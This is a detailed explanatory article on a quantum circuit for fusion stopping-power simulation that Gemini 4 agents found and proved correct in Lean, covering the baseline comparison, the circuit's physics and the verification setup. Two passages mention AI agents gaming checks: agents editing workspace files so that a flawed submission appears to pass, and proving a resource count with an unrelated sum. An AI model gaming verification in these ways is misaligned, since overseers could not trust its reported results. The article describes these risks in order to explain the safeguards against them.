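A pair's real energy is usually much smaller than 22.53 hartree. Two electrons one bohr apart, for example, have an electric energy of 1 hartree. The terms for different exchanges add up to their full total only if the two particles are at the same point. Otherwise they partly cancel. λ is a sum of absolute weights, so it leaves out both this cancellation and the one between the attraction of electrons to protons and the repulsion among electrons. In effect, the older circuit is sized for an arrangement in which every electron is at the same point as every other electron and every proton, which never happens in the fuel.

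### From λ to the baseline

One walk step takes 24,980 Toffoli gates, and Rubin and colleagues find that most of them move data. The circuit applies the interaction to a small set of working qubits, so it has to swap the momenta of the chosen particles into those qubits and back out afterwards. The choice of particles is in superposition, so the circuit needs controlled swaps for all 218 electrons every time. Their formula for this part gives 16,610 Toffoli gates, about two thirds of the total. They thought it unlikely that anyone could improve this part further without changing the protocol or the way the circuit represents the particles.

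Shirobokov and colleagues calculate the number of walk steps for a run of length t from equation 12 of the published paper:

N(t) = λt + (3^{2/3}/2)(λt)^{1/3} [log₂(1/ε)]^{2/3}

Here ε is the allowed error of 0.01. The second term hardly matters, since it adds only about 440 steps to 1.74 million for t = 1. The ten evolution times average 5.5.

| Average for one run | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
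| Walk steps | 1,744,784 × 5.5, plus the small second term | 9.60 × 10^6 |
| Toffoli gates | walk steps × 24,980 | 2.40 × 10^11 |
| T gates | Toffoli gates × 4 | 9.59 × 10^11 |
| Spacetime cost | T gates × 5,650 logical qubits | 5.42 × 10^15 |

Rubin and colleagues count only the largest contributions to the gate total, so a complete circuit built to their design would need somewhat more gates than they estimate. DeepMind counts every T gate in the new circuit, so the comparison slightly understates the saving.

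### Why the preprint gives a much higher number

The baseline uses 1.20 × 10^14 Toffoli gates over 500 runs. The preprint gives 1.992 × 10^17 for the same benchmark and number of runs, about 1,660 times as many. Both figures assume the same system, λ, number of Toffoli gates per walk step and number of qubits, so the difference must come from the number of steps.

The formula in the preprint has an extra factor of 2 in front and, as written, gives 2.40 × 10^14 Toffoli gates, which is still only about 1/830 of the preprint's total. The rest of the gap appears to come from an arithmetic mistake. Multiplying the formula's two terms instead of adding them gives 1.992 × 10^17, exactly the printed figure. Multiplying also reproduces the preprint's totals for its two other full-size systems, 2.121 × 10^20 for a proton in deuterium and 2.225 × 10^18 for a proton in carbon. This explanation is inferred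 from the numbers, but three matches to four digits are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

The factor of 2 probably disappeared because of the improvement that Berry and colleagues published in January 2024, between the preprint and the journal version. Dominic Berry is an author of both papers. Shirobokov and colleagues also cite generalized quantum signal processing, the technique behind that improvement, when they count one walk step for each step of the formula.

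The choice of baseline therefore makes DeepMind's saving look smaller. The saving would have appeared to be a factor of nearly 20,000 against the total printed in the preprint, or about 24 against the total from the preprint's formula as written.

### The rejected alternative

Rubin and colleagues also estimated the computing resources needed for a different way to simulate the motion, called a product formula. It divides the evolution into short time steps and alternates between the effects of electric forces and kinetic energy. Each effect is easy to apply by itself, and alternating quickly enough approximates both acting together. They designed an eighth-order formula, in which a sequence of 17 operations within each time step is chosen to cancel most of the error.

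Calculating the electric energy takes the most gates. This energy depends on one over the distance between two particles, so the circuit has to calculate an inverse square root for each of the 23,653 pairs of electrons. With about 2,395 Toffoli gates per pair in each of 17 operations, one time step takes nearly a billion Toffoli gates. A product formula needs far fewer time steps than quantum signal processing needs walk steps, but not few enough to offset the number of gates in each time step. The full calculation takes 1.40 × 10^15 Toffoli gates over 500 runs and uses 6,170 logical qubits.

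In the preprint, the other method needed 142 times as many Toffoli gates as the product formula, apparently because of a mistake in the other method's total. With the corrected total, the product formula needs 11.7 times as many Toffoli gates as the other method, so Shirobokov and colleagues do not use it as the baseline.

The product-formula estimate is less certain than the baseline. Rubin and colleagues considered it loose, and it covers only the electrons, which account for most of the computation. It also depends on a constant that they measured on systems of two to four particles and then applied to 218. The constant has little influence, though, because the number of time steps in an eighth-order formula depends on its eighth root. To close the gap on its own, the constant would have to be too large by a factor of several hundred million. More efficient arithmetic or tighter bounds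 on the energies could also reduce the total, but nobody has published an estimate that includes them for this benchmark.

### How fair the comparison is

Nicholas Rubin, Tanuj Khattar and Ryan Babbush co-wrote both the older estimate and the DeepMind paper. Guang Hao Low, one of the two inventors of quantum signal processing, also co-wrote the DeepMind paper. The team therefore knew the older method well but was not an independent judge of its own baseline. Other researchers can check the baseline because it follows from a few published parameters.

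No lower estimate for this benchmark appears to have been published between the 2024 paper and DeepMind's result, though related methods improved. *Efficient Simulation of Pre-Born-Oppenheimer Dynamics on a Quantum Computer* (Pocrnic, Loaiza and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that stores the positions of particles instead of their momenta and calculates the electric energy directly from the distance between two particles. The method was designed for chemical reactions, and the paper does not apply it to stopping power.

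Their largest example is a molecule with 234 moving particles, slightly more than the 219 in the fusion benchmark. Its λ is 2.16 × 10^5 hartree, about an eighth of the fusion benchmark's. Simulating the molecule for one femtosecond takes 2.73 × 10^11 Toffoli gates on 6,198 logical qubits. The gate count is proportional to the evolution time, so simulating it for the benchmark's average of 5.5 atomic units would take about 3.6 × 10^10 Toffoli gates. The spacetime cost of this shorter simulation would be about a sixth of the fusion baseline's.

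The two systems differ too much for this ratio to carry over directly. The molecule's grid is coarser, with points 0.33 bohr apart versus about 0.21 for the fusion benchmark, and a finer grid raises λ. Pocrnic and colleagues also cap the electric energy at very short distances, while DeepMind's specification requires the Hamiltonian from the older fusion paper. Even so, the comparison suggests that specialists using methods known by early 2026 could have reduced the fusion baseline considerably. The new circuit also moves the electrons to a grid of positions. The factor of 11.8 compares the new circuit with the best published estimate for this problem, and the improvement over the best circuit that known methods could have produced may well be smaller.

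DeepMind did update the baselines for its other two scientific simulations. For the photochemistry simulation, which uses the same 234-particle molecule, Shirobokov and colleagues applied a later result by Pocrnic and Motlagh that reduces the number of walk steps by a factor of about 1.36. That result would not have lowered the fusion baseline, whose step count is already almost exactly λt. For the cytochrome P450 simulation, recent improvements in circuit construction roughly halved the older baseline.

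The amount of earlier work may also help explain why the savings differ so much. Several groups had spent years reducing the quantum computing resources needed for calculations like the one for cytochrome P450, and the agents found a 2.49-fold saving for that calculation. Rubin and colleagues described their stopping-power estimate as, to their knowledge, the first analysis of a practically relevant simulation of quantum motion, and they expected further improvements to the algorithm.

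## What the new circuit does differently

Like the older circuit, the new one stores the particles in 3,948 qubits, simulates the same Hamiltonian, and repeats a walk step many times with a rotation between steps. The main difference is in the walk step, which uses 1.42 times as many T gates as the old one. But the new circuit needs 12.8 times fewer steps because λ, the sum of the Hamiltonian's weights, is much smaller.

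Shirobokov and colleagues point out that λ has to allow for every state the qubits can be in, including impossible ones with all 218 electrons in the same place. The older circuit applies the correct energy even to these impossible states. The new circuit applies a wrong but much smaller energy to many of them, and most of its advantage depends on this.

### Moving the electrons to a grid of positions

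In the older circuit, each electron's qubits always hold its momentum. Kinetic energy is easy to apply because it depends only on the stored momenta and leaves them unchanged. Electric forces are harder because they change the momenta. By Rubin and colleagues' formula, adding the exchanged momentum to one particle and subtracting it from the other takes only 168 of the step's 24,980 Toffoli gates. The problem is the number of possible exchanges, whose weights add up to 22.53 hartree per pair.

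A circuit that stores the particles' positions instead can apply the electric energy without changing any stored number, because the electric energy of two particles depends only on the distance between them. Kinetic energy becomes the difficult part, since it moves particles from one position to another.

The new circuit uses both the momentum and position descriptions in every walk step. While the qubits hold momenta, it applies the kinetic energy and the force between the alpha particle and the protons. It then converts all the electrons to positions on a grid, applies the forces on them from each other, the protons and the alpha particle, and converts them back to momenta.

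A standard routine called the quantum Fourier transform does the conversion. For a register with N possible values, it turns the momentum state |k⟩ into a superposition of all N positions:

|k⟩ → (1/√N) Σ e^{2πikx/N} |x⟩

The sum runs over the positions x from 0 to N − 1. With N = 4, for example, the momentum state |1⟩ becomes

½(|0⟩ + i|1⟩ − |2⟩ − i|3⟩).

All four positions are equally likely, and the amplitude makes a quarter turn in the complex plane from each position to the next. This illustrates the uncertainty principle, since a particle with a definite momentum has no definite position. Conversely, an equal superposition of all four momentum states becomes the single position |0⟩, because the contributions to the other three positions cancel.

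The circuit must transform three coordinates for each of 218 electrons, 654 in all, and later transform them back. Moving to positions halves each pair's contribution to λ, from 22.53 to 11.3 hartree, but Shirobokov and colleagues report that the extra gates in each step cancel this gain. The transform is useful because of the operations the circuit can perform once the electrons are on the grid.

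Switching between momentum and position was already familiar. The product formula, one of the two simulation methods that Rubin and colleagues analyzed, also uses quantum Fourier transforms to make this switch.

### Using Pauli exclusion

Each electron has a spin, which is either up or down. The state of several electrons must be antisymmetric, which means that exchanging two electrons with the same spin reverses the sign of its amplitude. If both are at the same grid point, exchanging them changes nothing, so the amplitude equals its own negative and must be zero. Two electrons with the same spin therefore never occupy the same point.

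Under the Pauli exclusion principle, a grid point can hold one electron with spin up and one with spin down, but not a third, because it would have the same spin as one of them. The electrons still obey this rule after the Fourier transform, because the circuit applies the same transform to every electron.

Exclusion limits how much electric energy the electrons near any one point can have. Rubin and colleagues had already used such a limit to estimate the error of their product formula. They calculated the energy of one electron with the others packed around it as tightly as the grid allows, one per grid point. The older circuit's λ does not account for exclusion.

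Suppose that an electron at a grid point near a proton has an energy of −5 hartree, a value chosen only for illustration. The energy of n electrons there is then −5n hartree. A circuit that applied this formula to every state would have to allow for all 218 electrons being at that point, with a total energy of −1,090 hartree.

Real electrons can only have n = 0, 1 or 2, so any formula that agrees with −5n for those three values will do. The new circuit uses one based on phases. It puts an ancilla in an equal superposition of 0 and 1, then checks every electron to see whether it is at the point. For each electron it finds there, it multiplies the amplitude by i if the ancilla is 0 and by −i if the ancilla is 1. With n electrons, the two parts of the superposition pick up the factors iⁿ and (−i)ⁿ. Reversing the ancilla's preparation makes the two parts interfere, and where the ancilla returns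 to 0 the effect is their average:

(iⁿ + (−i)ⁿ)/2 = cos(πn/2)

| Electrons at the point, n | iⁿ | (−i)ⁿ | Average, cos(πn/2) | 1 − n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | i | −i | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −i | i | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 |

The last two columns agree for zero, one and two electrons. Beyond that, 1 − n keeps falling and reaches −217 for 218 electrons, while the cosine stays between −1 and 1.

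In the example, the circuit gives the cosine a weight of 5 hartree. This produces energies of 5, 0 and −5 hartree for zero, one and two electrons, each 5 hartree above the correct values of 0, −5 and −10. Shifting every physical state's energy by the same amount changes only the overall phase, which is undetectable. The differences between the energies, which determine how the electrons move, are correct.

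The term therefore adds 5 hartree to λ, no matter how many electrons the qubits could represent at that point. A direct method would need a separate weight for each electron that might be there. The same approach works for repulsion between electrons, with the sign reversed and the nearby grid points chosen around an electron instead of a proton.

Multiplying an amplitude by i or −i takes only Clifford gates, but the checks use T gates because the circuit has to compare the position of each of the 218 electrons with the chosen point. The checks are one reason a new walk step takes more T gates than an old one.

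### Why the circuit can be wrong about unphysical states

The circuit applies the wrong energy to states with three or more electrons at one point. In the table, four electrons get the same value as none.

The specification allows this because it requires accurate results only for states that are antisymmetric under exchange of electrons with the same spin. The Hamiltonian never changes an electron's spin, so the qubits do not need to store it. Instead, the circuit must work for every way of dividing the 218 electrons into spin-up and spin-down groups. The Lean proof establishes that antisymmetric states have at most two electrons at any grid point, and uses this to show that the circuit meets the specification.

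The wrong energies also have no effect later in a run. The electrons start in an antisymmetric state, and both the true Hamiltonian and the altered one treat electrons with the same spin identically. The state therefore stays antisymmetric, and the electrons never reach an arrangement to which the circuit assigns the wrong energy.

The older circuit is designed to be correct for all states, including unphysical ones, so strictly speaking it solves a harder problem. A stopping power calculation doesn't need this, because every run starts from a physical state, so the comparison is still fair without it. The specification for the photochemistry simulation does require correct results for unphysical states, to match its own baseline, so the agents could not use exclusion in the same way there. Shirobokov and colleagues give this as an example of how a specification limits what agents can find.

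### Separating close pairs from distant ones

The exclusion-based method works best at short distances. Each grid point it covers adds its own potential to λ, and the number of grid points within a given distance grows with the cube of that distance. The potential also weakens with distance, so covering farther points saves less.

The new circuit therefore splits the potential between two particles into a short-range and a long-range part. The split is at 1.4 hartree, the potential between two electrons about 0.6 bohr apart. (Two isolated electrons at that distance would have an energy of about 1.7 hartree, but the potential in the periodic cube averages to zero, which lowers the value by about 0.2.) Shirobokov and colleagues say that beyond this distance the interaction is too weak for the savings to justify the extra gates.

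The benchmark has about 11 cubic bohr of space per electron, the volume of a cube with sides of 2.2 bohr. The short-range part covers only particles much closer together than the average spacing. At these short distances, the potential is strongest and the older method's weights are most wasteful.

The circuit applies the short-range part with the phase method and adds up the long-range part over all pairs in the ordinary way. This sum takes little computation because the long-range part is never more than 1.4 hartree for any pair. It contributes 0.74 hartree per pair to λ, about a thirtieth of the 22.53 hartree in the older circuit.

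The contribution is probably about 0.7, half of 1.4, because of another constant shift. Any number between 0 and 1.4 is 0.7 plus or minus at most 0.7, so if the circuit leaves out the constant 0.7, it only needs enough weight to cover the remainder. The number of pairs is fixed, so leaving out the constant again changes only the overall phase.

The benchmark has 70,741 electron-electron and electron-proton pairs, which contribute about 1.59 million hartree to λ in the older circuit. The Fourier transform alone would reduce this to about 800,000 hartree, or 11.3 per pair. In the new circuit, the long-range part of these pairs' interactions contributes only about 52,000 hartree. The new circuit's total λ is about 135,600 hartree, so the remaining 83,000 or so must come from the short-range part, the kinetic energy and the terms for the alpha particle.

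### Keeping the total momentum between steps

Protons generally lie between the points of the position grid, because warm dense hydrogen is not a crystal and the specification requires a circuit that works for protons at any positions. This doesn't matter in the older circuit, where a proton's position appears only as a phase attached to each exchange of momentum. But it is a problem for the new circuit, which has to count the electrons at particular grid points around the proton.

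The new circuit solves this by shifting all the electrons together. If the proton is at position R, the circuit moves every electron by −R, which puts the proton on a grid point without changing its distance from any electron. It then applies the interaction and moves the electrons back.

Shifting an electron takes little work while the qubits still hold momenta, because it only multiplies the amplitude for momentum k by e^{ik·R}. For all the electrons together, the factors combine into one:

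e^{ik₁·R} × e^{ik₂·R} × … = e^{i(k₁ + k₂ + …)·R} = e^{iP·R}

Here P is the total momentum of the electrons. Once the circuit knows P, a single phase shifts all 218 of them.

Calculating P takes many T gates because the circuit has to add up 218 momenta in each of three directions. The agents' earlier position-grid circuits did this four times in each walk step. They calculated P, shifted the electrons and cleared P by reversing the calculation. After applying the forces, they calculated P again, shifted the electrons back and cleared P the same way. These sums took about a fifth of the T gates in each step.

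Half of this work was redundant because each step ended by clearing P and the next began by calculating the same value again. P stays the same in between because the kinetic energy does not change any momentum. Forces between electrons do not change P either, since one electron gains the momentum the other loses. Only forces from the protons and the alpha particle can change P, and the circuit applies those forces to the electrons in the position part of the step.

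The final circuit therefore keeps P in its own register between steps. Each step uses the stored P to shift the electrons, then clears it before the position part. After the position part, the circuit calculates the new P, shifts the electrons back and leaves P in the register for the next step. This takes two sums per step instead of four.

The circuit can't also keep P during the position part. The protons and the alpha particle change the electrons' total momentum there, so the register would hold an old value. The circuit could no longer clear the register by recalculating P, and like any leftover scratch result, the old value would spoil the interference.

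The register has 42 qubits, 14 for each of three directions. Each electron's momentum in one direction is between −31 and 31, so the total for 218 electrons is between −6,758 and 6,758. Storing a number in that range takes 13 qubits for the size and one for the sign.

Halving the number of sums reduces the T gates in each walk step by 10%. Shirobokov and colleagues call this the second most significant improvement, though it is far smaller than the decrease in λ. Without it, the overall reduction would be about 10.6-fold instead of 11.8-fold. The extra storage takes only about 1% of the circuit's qubits.

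### The new resource counts

The new circuit divides a run of t atomic units of time into t segments of one unit each, and each segment takes 135,867 walk steps. λ, about 135,600 hartree, accounts for nearly all of these steps, and the few hundred others keep the error within its limit. Runs average 5.5 units, or about 747,000 steps. Each step uses roughly 141,500 T gates, so the total ranges from about 1.9 × 10^10 T gates for the shortest run to 1.9 × 10^11 for the longest. Initialization adds 59,600 T gates to each run, less than a millionth of the average total.

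| | Older circuit | New circuit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ (hartree) | 1,744,784 | 135,600 | 12.9 times lower |
| Walk steps per run (average) | 9.60 × 10^6 | 7.47 × 10^5 | 12.8 times fewer |
| T gates per walk step | about 99,900 | about 141,500 | 1.42 times more |
| T gates per run (average) | 9.59 × 10^11 | 1.06 × 10^11 | about 9 times fewer |
| Ancillas | 1,702 | 390 | 4.4 times fewer |
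| Logical qubits, including ancillas | 5,650 | 4,338 | 1.30 times fewer |
| Spacetime cost per run (average) | 5.42 × 10^15 | 4.59 × 10^14 | 11.8 times lower |

The number of T gates in a run falls by a factor of 12.8 ÷ 1.42, or about 9. Including the reduction in qubits gives the overall saving:

12.8 × 1.30 ÷ 1.42 ≈ 11.7

The small difference from 11.8 is due to rounding. With one more digit in each factor, the calculation is 12.84 × 1.302 ÷ 1.416 ≈ 11.8.

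Ancillas make up 9% of the qubits in the new circuit and 30% in the older one. The new circuit uses its 390 ancillas as follows:

| Purpose | Qubits |
|---|---|
| Workspace shared by all subroutines | 213 |
| Control and data for applying the Hamiltonian | 87 |
| Phase-gradient register | 48 |
| Total momentum of the electrons | 42 |

The shared workspace is the largest item. Every subroutine uses these qubits and returns them to zero so the next one can reuse them. The older design by Rubin and colleagues instead keeps temporary ancillas occupied in at least one place, so that the circuit can later undo some comparisons without more Toffoli gates.

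The phase-gradient register holds a fixed superposition. When the circuit adds a number to the register, the superposition stays the same but the amplitude picks up a phase proportional to that number. The circuit can therefore perform many different rotations by addition, instead of building each one from its own sequence of T gates. The specification does not allow a run to start with this superposition, so the circuit prepares it from zeros each time, and the T gate count includes that preparation.

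## How the agents found the circuit and how it was proved correct

People chose the fusion problem and defined exactly what would count as a solution. Teams of Gemini 4 agents then searched for circuits and proved that they worked. According to Shirobokov and colleagues, the researchers did not give the agents circuit ideas at the start or steer the search while it ran.

### The specification

The researchers stated the problem in a specification, a Lean file that defines the Hamiltonian, the allowed electron states, the permitted error and how to count cost. The file leaves gaps for the agents to fill: the number of ancillas, the circuit, its claimed cost, and proofs that the circuit is correct and costs no more than claimed. The word "sorry" marks each gap, and Lean does not treat a proof as complete while any gap remains.

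The specification sets out how the 3,948 system qubits store the particles, and it allows any circuit of Clifford gates, T gates and measurements that evolves them correctly. An agent could therefore have submitted a product formula instead of a sequence of walk steps.

The researchers put their knowledge of the field into this file. They decided to require accurate results only for physically allowed electron states, and the agents worked out how to use that freedom.

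凤凰网's *谷歌Gemini 4智能体优化量子算法* (2026), a Chinese news report on DeepMind's announcement, adds that the researchers supervised the agents' progress. This fits the paper if supervision meant following the results and revising the specification. After the search, the researchers studied the verified circuits to find which changes produced the savings.

### From a prompt to a verified circuit

Each researcher ran a separate team of agents and gave it a general instruction to reduce the resources the circuit needed. Some teams were a single agent working on one circuit. Others were hierarchies in which different agents designed subroutines, analyzed errors and wrote Lean proofs. All the large autonomous runs used a version of the model called Gemini 4 Carbon.

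An agent with an idea for a more efficient circuit could first estimate the improvement numerically or simulate a small piece of the circuit on an ordinary computer. It then had to write the circuit and its proof in Lean. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. If a step failed, Lean returned an error showing where, and the agent revised its work and tried again. The result of the check doesn't depend on how the agent came up with the proof, so the agents could guess, experiment and borrow.

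A finished submission went to a separate verifier, which rebuilt the proof in a clean environment and compared it with the specification. A submission passed only if it met these conditions:

- The theorems, and every definition behind them, matched the specification.
- The proof had no gaps and used no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.
- The proved cost equaled the claimed cost.

Grading took place outside the agents' workspace because agents can edit the files there in ways that make a flawed submission appear to pass. The researchers and their teams corrected flaws found in the specifications.

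This arrangement lets people trust a verified circuit after reading only the specification and the definitions it uses. That reading is still demanding, but it takes far less time than checking every step of a proof about 10^11 gates.

### The wiki and the conferences

The teams shared their work through a wiki with a directory for each problem. The stopping-power directory held the best verified circuit so far, smaller pieces of Lean proof for other teams to reuse, and notes on which ideas were verified, promising or dead ends. The verifier checked the circuits and the pieces of proof. The notes went through a review but needed no formal proof, so a promising idea could still be wrong.

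By default, a new circuit replaced the best one on the wiki only if it reduced the cost by at least 5%. This threshold kept the other teams from constantly adapting to small updates. A smaller reduction also qualified if the new version shortened the Lean code by at least 20%, because long files take longer to check and can exceed the amount of text an agent can work with at once.

The teams also held a conference on a shared forum every four hours. Agents asked questions, criticized each other's claims and proposed constructions for other teams to try. The rules encouraged direct replies, because agents on an unstructured message board tend to post status reports that nobody answers. A claim made at a conference counted as a result only after a team had proved it and the verifier had accepted the proof.

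### How the fusion circuit developed

In one exchange about the fusion circuit, the teams worked on shrinking a register of ancillas that several subroutines share. Teams 2 and 3 reduced it from 288 to 231 qubits over five successive wiki records, with suggestions and criticism from Team 1 at the conferences. It fell to 210 in later records.

Those 78 qubits are less than 2% of the final circuit's total, so the exchange shows how the teams cooperated better than it explains the saving. Given the 5% threshold, the five records presumably also included larger improvements.

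One team proved in a note that a tempting shortcut could not work, which stopped two proposals from other teams. In another case, one team wrote pieces of proof, a second imported them, and a third reused them in its stopping-power circuit. A change at the 49th iteration noticeably reduced the resources the circuit needed, but the final circuit does not include that change.

Shirobokov and colleagues tried to measure how much the teams gained from each other. Once both the wiki and the conferences were active, they classified each verified improvement by where its new idea came from. Other teams' ideas accounted for 13% of the gain on the fusion circuit and 63% on the cytochrome P450 calculation. The average over the three scientific simulations was 39%, with 24% from conferences and 15% from the wiki.

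These are shares of the logarithm of the cost reduction, so ideas that cut the cost by the same factor get equal credit. If a team halves the cost with its own idea and then halves it again with another team's, each idea gets 50% of the credit, even though the first saved twice as much in absolute terms.

The paper acknowledges that credit is often hard to separate, because a single proof may combine a team's own work with material from the wiki and a conference. The measure also tracks where new ideas came from, not whose circuit a team started with, so a team that used its own idea to improve another team's best circuit from the wiki would get all the credit for that improvement. The 13% may therefore understate how much the fusion teams relied on each other. Even so, the paper's general conclusion that the best solutions came from collaboration is less well supported in the fusion case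 than in the other two.

### What the theorem states

The correctness theorem applies to every combination of the following:

- any arrangement of the 216 protons in the cube
- any starting momentum for the alpha particle that fits the periodic cube and is no more than 29,376 atomic units, which corresponds to a velocity of about 4
- any evolution time t from 1 to 10 atomic units, in whole numbers
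- any division of the 218 electrons into spin-up and spin-down groups
- any state |ψ⟩ of the particles that is antisymmetric under exchange of electrons with the same spin

In each case, the theorem establishes that the circuit's overall effect, W, satisfies

‖W(|ψ⟩ ⊗ |0…0⟩) − e^{iφ}(e^{-iHt}|ψ⟩) ⊗ |0…0⟩‖ ≤ 0.01

The symbol ⊗ joins the state of the particles to the state of the ancillas. The first term is what the circuit produces when it starts with all ancillas at zero. The second is the ideal result, in which the particles have evolved for exactly time t and the ancillas are back at zero. The factor e^{iφ} is the undetectable overall phase. The double bars stand for the distance between the two states.

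A distance of 0.01 means that, for any measurement at the end of a run, the chance of any given result differs from the ideal chance by at most one percentage point. The chance of finding an ancilla that has not returned to zero is at most 0.01², or one in 10,000.

The theorem covers a family of circuits. No qubits store the protons' positions, so whoever builds the circuit must supply them as ordinary numbers. Longer evolution times also need longer circuits. The proof covers all of the infinitely many possible arrangements of the protons in the cube.

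A second theorem shows that the spacetime cost over the 500 runs of a full calculation is at most 229,357,900,876,653,900, which is 4,338 qubits multiplied by 52,871,807,486,550 T gates.

### How Lean checks a quantum program

The inequality above is about W, a mathematical operation. A circuit is a list of gates and measurements, so a separate part of the proof has to show that this list carries out W. DeepMind's Lean library does this with Hoare logic, a method for proving that programs do what they should. The library builds on Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, and on an existing collection of definitions from quantum information.

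A statement in Hoare logic has a precondition, a program and a postcondition. It asserts that if the precondition holds before the program runs, the postcondition holds afterwards. For example:

{x = 2}  x := x + 1  {x = 3}

Lean proves such statements by working backwards through the program, one instruction at a time, from the condition that must hold at the end to the condition that must hold at the start. For example, if a program adds 1 to x and must end with x = 3, it must start with x = 2.

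In a quantum program, a condition can hold to a degree between 0 and 1. A qubit in the state a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ satisfies "the qubit is 0" to the degree |a|², the probability of measuring 0. The program is correct if its final state satisfies the postcondition at least as well as its starting state satisfied the precondition.

Here is a small program with two instructions:

1. Measure an ancilla and record the result, m.
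2. If m = 1, apply an X gate to the ancilla. If m = 0, do nothing.

The postcondition here is that the ancilla is 0. If m = 0, the measurement has left the ancilla at 0. If m = 1, the ancilla is at 1 and the X gate flips it to 0. The postcondition therefore holds for any starting state, so no precondition is needed.

This program resets an ancilla, but it could still ruin a simulation. If the ancilla held a copy of a data qubit, measuring the ancilla would also measure the data and destroy its superposition. A postcondition about the ancillas alone is therefore too weak. Under the library's definition, a subroutine is correct if, for every property that someone could measure in the data, the program is at least as likely to end with clean ancillas and that property as W is to produce that property. The same holds for the opposite property, and the two probabilities add up to 1, so neither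 can be higher than it would be under W. The program must therefore act exactly as W does.

The same example shows how the library counts T gates when their number depends on a measurement result. Suppose the circuit needs four T gates if m = 1 and none if m = 0. The specification counts four, the number in the branch that uses the most, even though the average is two if both results are equally likely. The fusion circuit's T gate count is therefore an upper limit, and an actual run might use fewer.

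### What Lean proves and what people chose

| | Proved in Lean | Chosen or estimated by people |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | The circuit follows the specified Hamiltonian to within 0.01 | The Hamiltonian, the momentum grid, the size of the cube and the fixed protons |
| Starting state | The result holds for every allowed state | Which states the runs start from and how to prepare them |
| Cost | The new circuit uses no more qubits and T gates than stated | The rule that only T gates and qubits count, and the number of runs |
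| Saving | The new circuit's side of the comparison | The baseline's side |

Lean cannot check whether the Hamiltonian's momentum grid is fine enough to represent real hydrogen. If fixing the protons or keeping the cube small distorts the stopping power, a verified circuit will still reproduce the distortion.

The proof covers the motion between the start and the final measurement. It does not cover preparing the electrons, reading out the alpha particle's energy, or the approximate density functional theory behind the starting state. Shirobokov and colleagues also exclude preparation and readout from their resource estimate because they consider their contribution negligible.

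The counting rule leaves out Clifford gates and measurements, which is a common convention. The baseline's count also assumes that each Toffoli gate takes four T gates. The new circuit's count doesn't need that assumption, because the agents had to break the circuit down into Clifford gates, T gates and measurements, and the proof applies to it in that form.

### Whether anyone knows the rotation angles

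The rotations between walk steps need angles that an ordinary computer calculates beforehand. Lean can prove that suitable angles exist without finding them, just as a mathematician can prove that a continuous curve that starts below zero and ends above it must cross zero somewhere, without calculating where.

The proof for the photochemistry simulation takes this approach. It shows that suitable values exist for all 3,326,848 rotations, and that a sequence of Clifford and T gates can approximate each one closely enough. This proves the error and the number of T gates, but nobody has calculated the angles for a sequence that long. Shirobokov and colleagues note that a known method could do so in a reasonable number of steps, and that the angles for the older circuit for the same molecule haven't been calculated either.

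It is not specified whether the fusion proof lists its rotations or only shows that they exist. The fusion circuit uses the same technique, so either is possible. Each segment of a run has only about a twenty-fourth as many walk steps as the photochemistry circuit, and a single list of angles could serve every segment. If the proof only shows that the angles exist, someone would still have to calculate them before a quantum computer could run the circuit.

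### Why testing cannot replace the proof

Several other groups used language models to design quantum circuits in 2026, and they mostly checked the results by running tests. In the October work, Anthropic gave Claude plain-language descriptions of eight circuits, and an automated evaluator checked and scored each design. Gu and colleagues report that seven of Claude's circuits used fewer Toffoli gates and fewer qubits than the best earlier ones. For the eighth task, finding inverses in modular arithmetic, Claude found a new design with a better trade-off between Toffoli gate count and qubit count.

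The evaluator can test these circuits because their gates let it follow just one string of bits and a plus or minus sign through each sampled run, according to the Taiwanese news report *Claude提出新量子電路，如何省下計算過程的「草稿」？* (林, 2026). At the end, it checks the answer, the sign and whether the working qubits are clean. Some of the tasks tolerate a small failure rate. One of these, a calculation on elliptic curves, took about 53 hours, and people occasionally asked Claude to explore more widely.

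An ordinary computer cannot run this kind of test on the fusion circuit because the move to the position grid can spread a single electron over about 250,000 positions. The next steps depend on how the amplitudes interfere, so the evaluator would have to track the amplitude of every combination of positions for all 218 electrons. The number of qubits is not the main obstacle, since an ordinary computer can easily track a string of several thousand bits.

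Testing a smaller version of the circuit would leave too much unchecked. Simulating two or three electrons on a coarse grid could reveal a wrong sign or a missing gate, but small errors also accumulate over a full run. The longest run has about 1.36 million walk steps. If their errors simply added up, each step's error could be no more than about seven billionths to keep the total within 0.01. An error slightly above that limit would be very hard to notice in a small test, yet it would invalidate the full circuit's guarantee.

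DeepMind's agents did rely on testing for the arcsine circuit, which computes an ordinary function and can use the same restricted kind of gates. Using tests that took seconds, they cut the spacetime cost from at least 1.08 × 10^8 to 498,168, a factor of more than 200. They then switched to Lean and reached 369,800, a further factor of about 1.35, partly by using gates that the tests could not handle. Tests are a very effective way to search where they are possible, which they are not for the fusion problem. Where they are possible, proof adds comparatively little to the saving.

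Two other projects show the limits of testing. *Quantum Circuit Generation via test-time learning with large language models* (2026) describes a search over circuits with up to 20 qubits and 35 gates. An ordinary computer can list all of the roughly one million amplitudes of a 20-qubit register. In *Agentic AI for Discovering Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits* (2026), a language model writes programs that generate error-correction circuits, and a verifier checks exhaustively that the circuits tolerate faults. Those circuits contain only Clifford gates and measurements, so ordinary computers can simulate them efficiently. The paper lists gates outside the Clifford group, which include the T gate, as future work.

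### Other quantum proofs in Lean

*Lean-QuantumAlg* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, October 2026) also used Lean for quantum algorithms. It presented a framework in which AI agents proved nine known algorithms correct, including quantum attacks on two widely used forms of encryption. DeepMind's agents had to find new circuits as well as prove them correct.

Zhang and colleagues warn that a valid proof can still support a misleading claim about the resources a circuit needs. Their example is a circuit that swaps two qubits using three CNOT gates. An agent might prove that the circuit works, then claim to prove its gate count by showing that 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Both proofs are valid, but the sum isn't derived from the circuit. A resource count can also be too low because it treats a whole subroutine as one gate.

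DeepMind's specification guards against this by applying both theorems to the same circuit. The library counts the T gates in the list of gates that the correctness proof covers, and an agent cannot define a new gate and declare that it uses few T gates. Unlike DeepMind's specification, the framework by Zhang and colleagues also limits the classical computation that an algorithm needs. DeepMind's figure includes all 500 runs but not the work of calculating rotation angles or fitting a line to the measured energies.

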